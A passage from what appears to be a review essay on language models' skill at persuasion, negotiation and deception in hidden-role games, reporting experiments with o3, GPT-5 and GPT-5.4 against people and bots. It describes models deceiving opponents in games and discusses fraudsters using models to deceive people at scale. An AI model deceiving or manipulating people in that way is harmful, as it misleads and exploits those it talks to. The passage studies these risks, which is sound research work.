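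A model's success at persuading people is therefore weak evidence that it has a theory of mind, and failing a theory-of-mind test is no reason to consider a model harmless. Anyone who had seen only o3's 6% success rate with the bot would have badly underestimated how well it would persuade people.

The revealed condition may be the better guide to some kinds of misuse. Advertisers and fraudsters often have a person's purchase history, posts or messages, and can put them in a model's prompt. In the third experiment, the researchers gave o3 similar information, the target's survey answers about the policies, and it won nearly every game. Eighteen games are too few to tell how much the answers helped.

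However, knowing what someone wants doesn't always help a model. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, warranty and delivery date. In some negotiations, one side got a ranked list of the other's priorities. The informed agents identified these priorities in their reasoning early on, and with roughly 70% accuracy by the midpoint, but they didn't get better deals.

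Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's average result from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is ideal. The seller's result fell from 0.45 to 0.40, though that drop could be chance. Sellers mostly used this information to give buyers what they wanted. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Requiring agents to name something they wanted in return for each concession didn't make their deals more efficient.

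Both experiments gave a model accurate information about another party, and only o3 benefited from it. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In the persuasion task, one message with the right two facts can be enough, whereas the seller in the car negotiation has to trade concessions over many turns while the buyer makes demands. Cosentino and colleagues tested models only against other models, and a person might respond differently to the same seller.

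Moore and colleagues suspect that people would beat o3 at persuading listeners who examine each argument carefully, because a tailored argument should matter more to such listeners. Only a bot played that role in their experiments, and they leave the idea for future work.

### Bargaining with people

Negotiation is a useful middle case because the two sides talk freely, as people do outside games, but researchers can still score the result. Language models also already negotiate with the public. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a bargaining agent that thousands of individual sellers have tried on Xianyu, a large Chinese second-hand marketplace.

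Zhu and colleagues had students at the end of a business school negotiation course bargain with GPT-5 in writing. They measured each side's share of the "pie", which is the total that both gain by agreeing instead of walking away:

$$p_i=\frac{u_i-b_i}{(u_1-b_1)+(u_2-b_2)}.$$

Here $u_i$ is what the deal is worth to side $i$, and $b_i$ is what that side could get elsewhere. Suppose a seller has another offer of $500,000 for a property and the buyer would pay up to $600,000. The pie is $100,000, and a price of $540,000 gives the seller 40% of it.

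In an exercise like this one, where the only issue was the price of a property, students got 39.7% of the pie and GPT-5 got 60.3% across 68 sessions. GPT-5 did significantly better than the students whether or not it had extra software to help it track the negotiation and plan. But the students were always the sellers and GPT-5 was always the buyer. Zhu and colleagues didn't report how two students would have split the same pie, so some of GPT-5's advantage may have come from its role.

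In the second exercise, a recruiter and a job candidate negotiated several terms at once, with roles assigned at random. The students had just been taught this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had the planning software. Over 40 sessions, the students got 53.8% of the pie and GPT-5 got 46.2%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.27). GPT-5 roughly matched the trained students, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either side.

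A model can do very well with a copy of itself and less well with a person. In a similar job negotiation, pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96% of the largest possible joint value, compared with 87% for pairs of students. Like DORA's results in Diplomacy, the GPT-5 result is weak evidence of how well the model would work with a stranger.

People may also treat an AI differently if they know it is an AI. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, tested this with 78 participants at the University of Osaka, some of whom bargained with each other and some with GPT-5.4. Two players had up to three stages to divide 100 points, and they could exchange only offers, not messages. The first player made an offer. If the second player rejected it, they made a counteroffer, and if the first player rejected that, the first player made a final offer. Each move to a new stage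 multiplied the value of the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

We can find the purely selfish strategy by working backwards. In the last stage, the first player could keep practically all 100 points, which would be worth 36 after two delays. To avoid reaching that stage, the second player would have to offer 60 points in the middle stage, since 0.6 × 60 = 36. That would leave the second player with 40 points, worth 16 after one delay. A selfish first player who expected a selfish opponent would therefore open by offering 16 points.

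People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. They proposed an even split in 27 of 130 games with another person, but in only nine games with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers, so it behaved much like a moderately generous person and did not visibly adapt to its opponent.

People accepted offers of less than half the points about equally often from GPT-5.4 (86.0%) and from a person (85.3%). They accepted 97.6% of GPT-5.4's low offers when its earnings might go to another participant. Commercial bargaining agents usually represent someone, so people outside the laboratory may also be more willing to accept a poor offer from an AI if they think rejecting it would hurt a person.

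Fu and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which people playing retailers bargained with language models playing suppliers. The results were mostly similar to those of bargaining between people. The models obtained higher wholesale prices only when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange offers but not talk, which suggests that the models' advantage didn't come from conversation.

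Players can also reach similar outcomes through different behavior. In the bargaining game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people made strategic concessions motivated by fairness, while language models bargained conservatively and accepted most offers. An agent that accepts most offers may do well with fair-minded people but badly with someone who notices the habit.

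These experiments show that models can compete with people in short negotiations, but not that they do so by understanding the other side. Most of the results involve students with modest sums at stake. Zhu and colleagues note that real negotiations often involve more than two parties and preferences that are ambiguous or depend on the context.

### Arguments for and against extrapolating

The best argument for treating game results as a warning is that the latest games use general-purpose models. The model behind the Astra minion that arranged its own execution to make its partner look honest is also used to write emails and code. If a model can learn to manage a false story from text alone, anyone with access to it could try to use that skill on real people. Those people would often be easier targets than other players, since they aren't looking for a liar. The persuasion experiments support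 this, because o3 did far better with people than with the bot when it had to discover what its target knew and wanted.

One reply is that the victims in those games were also language models, and people might not make the specific error the Undertaker made in vouching for Harper. In the one game where researchers directly counted attempts to persuade people, CICERO's succeeded only about half as often as human players'. When o3 persuaded people, it mostly did so without finding out what they believed, so its success can't confirm that the skill shown in hidden-role games is what persuades people outside them.

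This reply weakens the game results as evidence, but it does little to reduce the concern about misuse. A model can be useful to a fraudster without understanding its victims or succeeding often. A Werewolf player who fools one opponent in a hundred loses, but a model that deceives 1% of 100,000 people has deceived 1,000, and it can drop the rest without penalty. Win rates against a handful of alert opponents don't measure this kind of threat.

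The best argument against carryover is that a high rating in Werewolf is evidence only of skill at Werewolf. CICERO relied on a huge archive of human games and a complete list of possible moves, neither of which exists for a friendship or an election. Models trained on hidden-role games improved mainly at similar games, and one learned to deceive the opponent it had trained against but not a new one. Outside games, a model would also face people who can walk away, consult someone else and remember a lie for years.

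This argument is convincing for CICERO and for small models trained on particular games, but less so for general models, which can talk about almost any subject without a list of moves. The argument also assumes that influencing people in open settings takes more skill than winning a game. For short conversations with cooperative strangers, the persuasion experiments suggest it takes less. The argument is stronger for influence that lasts for months, because the target has time to compare what a model said with what happened. None of the experiments with people lasted that long.

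Game results could also make a model look safer than it is. A model might lose at Blood on the Clocktower because it forgets who claimed which character, yet still be very good at talking one lonely person into sending money. Researchers could test how well game results carry over by ranking a dozen models in hidden-role games and again by how well they persuade people. If the rankings matched even among models of similar general ability, the games would be measuring something useful about influence. Moore and colleagues tested only o3 with human targets, and Zhu and colleagues tested only GPT-5, so neither experiment allows that comparison.
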